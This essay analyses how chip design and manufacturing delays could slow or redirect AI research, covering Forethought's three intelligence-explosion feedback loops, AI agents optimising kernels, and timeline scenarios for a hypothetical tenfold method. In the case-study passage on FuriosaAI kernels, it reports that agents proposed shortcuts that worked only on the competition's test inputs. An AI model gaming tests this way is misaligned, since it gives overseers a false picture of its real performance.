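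A small test chip would let engineers measure the speed and energy use of the new circuits directly. Foundries let several customers share a wafer and a set of masks, which makes a small design much cheaper to manufacture. A simple chip might take about 15 months, as Google's first TPU did. But a small chip can't train a large model. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), on Normal Computing's eight-cell prototype, calculates that the design would begin to outperform a GPU on problems with about 3,000 dimensions, but states that only larger hardware can provide true evidence.

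### Starting the chip before the method is proven

A company could start designing a chip as soon as a method looked promising, and test the method while the design was under way. If the tests take six months, the chip could be ready up to six months sooner. If each design costs $100 million and only one in ten promising methods works out, designing a chip for each of the ten would cost $1 billion, about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The design cost will fall if AI agents do most of the work.

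Starting early raises the risk of a respin, because researchers would still be changing the method. Designers could leave more of the chip programmable, but that would make it less efficient. A company would also be unlikely to order wafers for hundreds of thousands of chips before the method had passed its tests.

Companies that already make accelerators could instead add the new circuits to a chip whose architecture they haven't settled yet. The team, suppliers and factory capacity would already be in place. OpenAI, for example, says the third generation of its chip is taking shape.

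### The three feedback loops

So far, each method has had to wait for its hardware once. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers what happens if AI keeps improving all the steps that produce better AI. It describes three feedback loops:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
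| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and produce chips | About 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, with robots | Years to build fabs | About 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

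Chip production is the slowest loop but has the best chance of accelerating, because a loop's strength doesn't depend on the length of its delay. Each loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Forethought estimates that each past doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, though it expects less from thinking alone. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so any improvement in the robots makes the loop accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

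Even if the production loop accelerated, that would do little to speed up the first method that needed new hardware. Suppose the first round takes four years and each later round takes three quarters as long as the one before. The second round would take three years, and about 12 years would pass before a round took less than a year.

Forethought describes three scenarios. In the fastest, software improves a million-fold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before the slower hardware loops begin. In the middle scenario, software improves about a thousand-fold and then slows down, and the hardware loops start slowly. In the most gradual one, neither software nor chip technology accelerates without the production loop. So whether the first new chip comes quickly depends on how much AI can improve while running on existing chips.

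According to an appendix to the paper, algorithms designed together with new hardware have some of the longest delays of any software improvement. Forethought doesn't expect these delays to hold back the software loop, because it thinks such algorithms contribute less to progress than new training runs and fine-tuning do. That may be right about the overall pace, but these algorithms would still face long delays.

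### Can more research shorten physical work?

A sceptic would reply that adding researchers doesn't speed up physical work. Wafers would still take months to process, and engineers would still have to wait for finished wafers before they could learn how to raise the yield. If ASML's output of lithography machines grows by about 30% a year, as planned, it will take more than two and a half years to double.

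Wafer processing delays the first working chip, while slow yield learning matters most for a new process or a new kind of device. The supply of chipmaking machines limits total computing power, but it hardly affects a first batch of 100,000 accelerators, which needs few wafers.

Some of the delays can certainly shrink. The gap in construction time between Taiwanese and American fabs shows how much depends on permits, experience and working hours, and companies can pay for buildings and machines in advance. Robots could work around the clock and eventually build the machines too, but the robots would have to be built first. Better process control could find a fault on the day it occurs instead of months later, which would reduce the number of trials. The case for large time savings is good for construction and yield, but weaker for wafer processing, where the steps themselves take time even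 for customers who pay to skip the queue.

### How the delay could affect which methods researchers find

Hardware delays may affect the direction of AI research more than its speed. An automated laboratory might test each idea for a week on its own GPUs and keep those that make training faster. It would drop the example method, which scores 0.5 because it trains half as fast as the present one, and keep a small refinement that makes the present method 5% faster and so scores 1.05. After thousands of rounds, the laboratory would have a highly refined version of the present method. Its progress would look fast throughout, and nobody would notice that it had dropped a method that would have been better on new hardware.

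Human researchers have the same bias, as Hooker describes in *The Hardware Lottery*. AI agents could make it stronger because they run many more rounds of selection and are best at programming the chips already installed. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, cites a test in which GPT-5.2 solved 92% of tasks in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, but only 14% in Ascend C, which has little public code. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) reports that some agents learned to call Nvidia's existing matrix library instead of writing kernels, though a human engineer might reasonably do the same. Oliaro and colleagues cite research showing that language models search greedily from what they already know. In their own project, every large gain came after a human asked a question that moved the agent to a different part of the problem or rejected a limit it had claimed.

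But Chun's own results suggest that agents can largely overcome their unfamiliarity with a chip in about two weeks. In September 2026, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra spent 12 days working on an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The accelerator has its own sparsely documented programming language, so the agents began by summarising the manual, measuring the chip and collecting 141 rules about what its compiler would accept. Their kernels for three parts of a language model ended up 9.3 times as fast as the official baseline, and took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to load the model's weights. The agents also proposed shortcuts that worked only on the competition's test inputs. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first and later banned them. However, the agents had a real chip to measure, which nobody has for a new paradigm.

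Automation could also make more labour available for unusual ideas. If research labour grew 900-fold, as in the scenario described earlier, 1% of it would be nine times today's entire workforce, although these researchers would still need chips for their experiments. The laboratory could also score methods by counting operations instead of hours, which would give the example method a score of 10. But a simple count would also favour methods that no chip could run well, so the laboratory would need to estimate the chip resources each operation would require.

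Several observations would count against the idea that hardware delays steer research:

- Automated laboratories publish methods that need fewer operations but run slowly on GPUs.
- Companies start designing chips for methods that their AI systems found.
- Researchers manage to rewrite most hardware-dependent methods for GPUs without losing the advantage, so that little of value gets lost.

There is a little evidence of the first kind. Wu and colleagues used AI to help propose hypotheses, design experiments and write proofs for a training method whose hardware doesn't exist at scale. But people chose the subject, and a laboratory that let its AI choose might not have studied this method. Jalapeño, the best-known chip that AI helped design, is for the current paradigm.

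### A tenfold better method, discovered today

Suppose researchers discover the example method on 5 December 2026, and it needs a new digital chip that existing factories can make. Agents immediately start rewriting it to run on GPUs and tuning its kernels. If the rewriting works as in the example above, a developer could start training a leading model with it between January and June 2027, with a twofold gain instead of a tenfold one.

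If it doesn't work, the method needs its own chip. By about June 2027, a test on 5,000 GPUs could show whether the tenfold saving holds at a thousandth of frontier scale, and simulations could give a first estimate of the chip's speed. FPGAs could run the main circuits in the second half of 2027, once engineers have written the RTL. A simple test chip could be working by March 2028.

The next table shows when chips could exist in large numbers. Installing them would take another two to five months. The last two columns give the new method's remaining advantage on its own chip, and a number below 1 means the present method has overtaken it. As before, the present method becomes three times as efficient every year. The new method's efficiency stays the same in one column and doubles every year in the other.

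| Route | Chips in large numbers | Advantage if the new method stands still | Advantage if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant design, and AI shortens later steps as far as seems plausible | July 2028 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| New circuits join a chip already being planned | March 2029 to March 2030 | 0.8 to 0.3 | 4.0 to 2.7 |
| New project at Jalapeño's pace | May 2030 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| New project at an ordinary pace | December 2029 to December 2031 | 0.4 to 0.04 | 3.0 to 1.3 |
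| Same, but design starts after six months of tests | June 2030 to June 2032 | 0.2 to 0.02 | 2.4 to 1.1 |

If nobody improves the new method, the present one catches up with it in January 2029, and only the fastest route is worth taking. If researchers improve it while they wait for the chip, every route is worth taking, though the slowest ones only barely. Improving the method during the wait therefore matters as much as the speed of the chip project.

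Automated research would speed up improvement in both the present method and the new one. If it made all software progress eight times as fast, a tenfold lead would last about three months instead of 25 with no work on the new method. With work on both methods, it would last eight or nine months instead of more than five and a half years. The new method would then lose far more of its lead in each month of waiting for hardware than it would today, and a company would have even more reason to stay with methods that run on the chips it owns. That would change if the present method approached its limits and stopped improving, because the new method would then keep its lead until its chips arrived.
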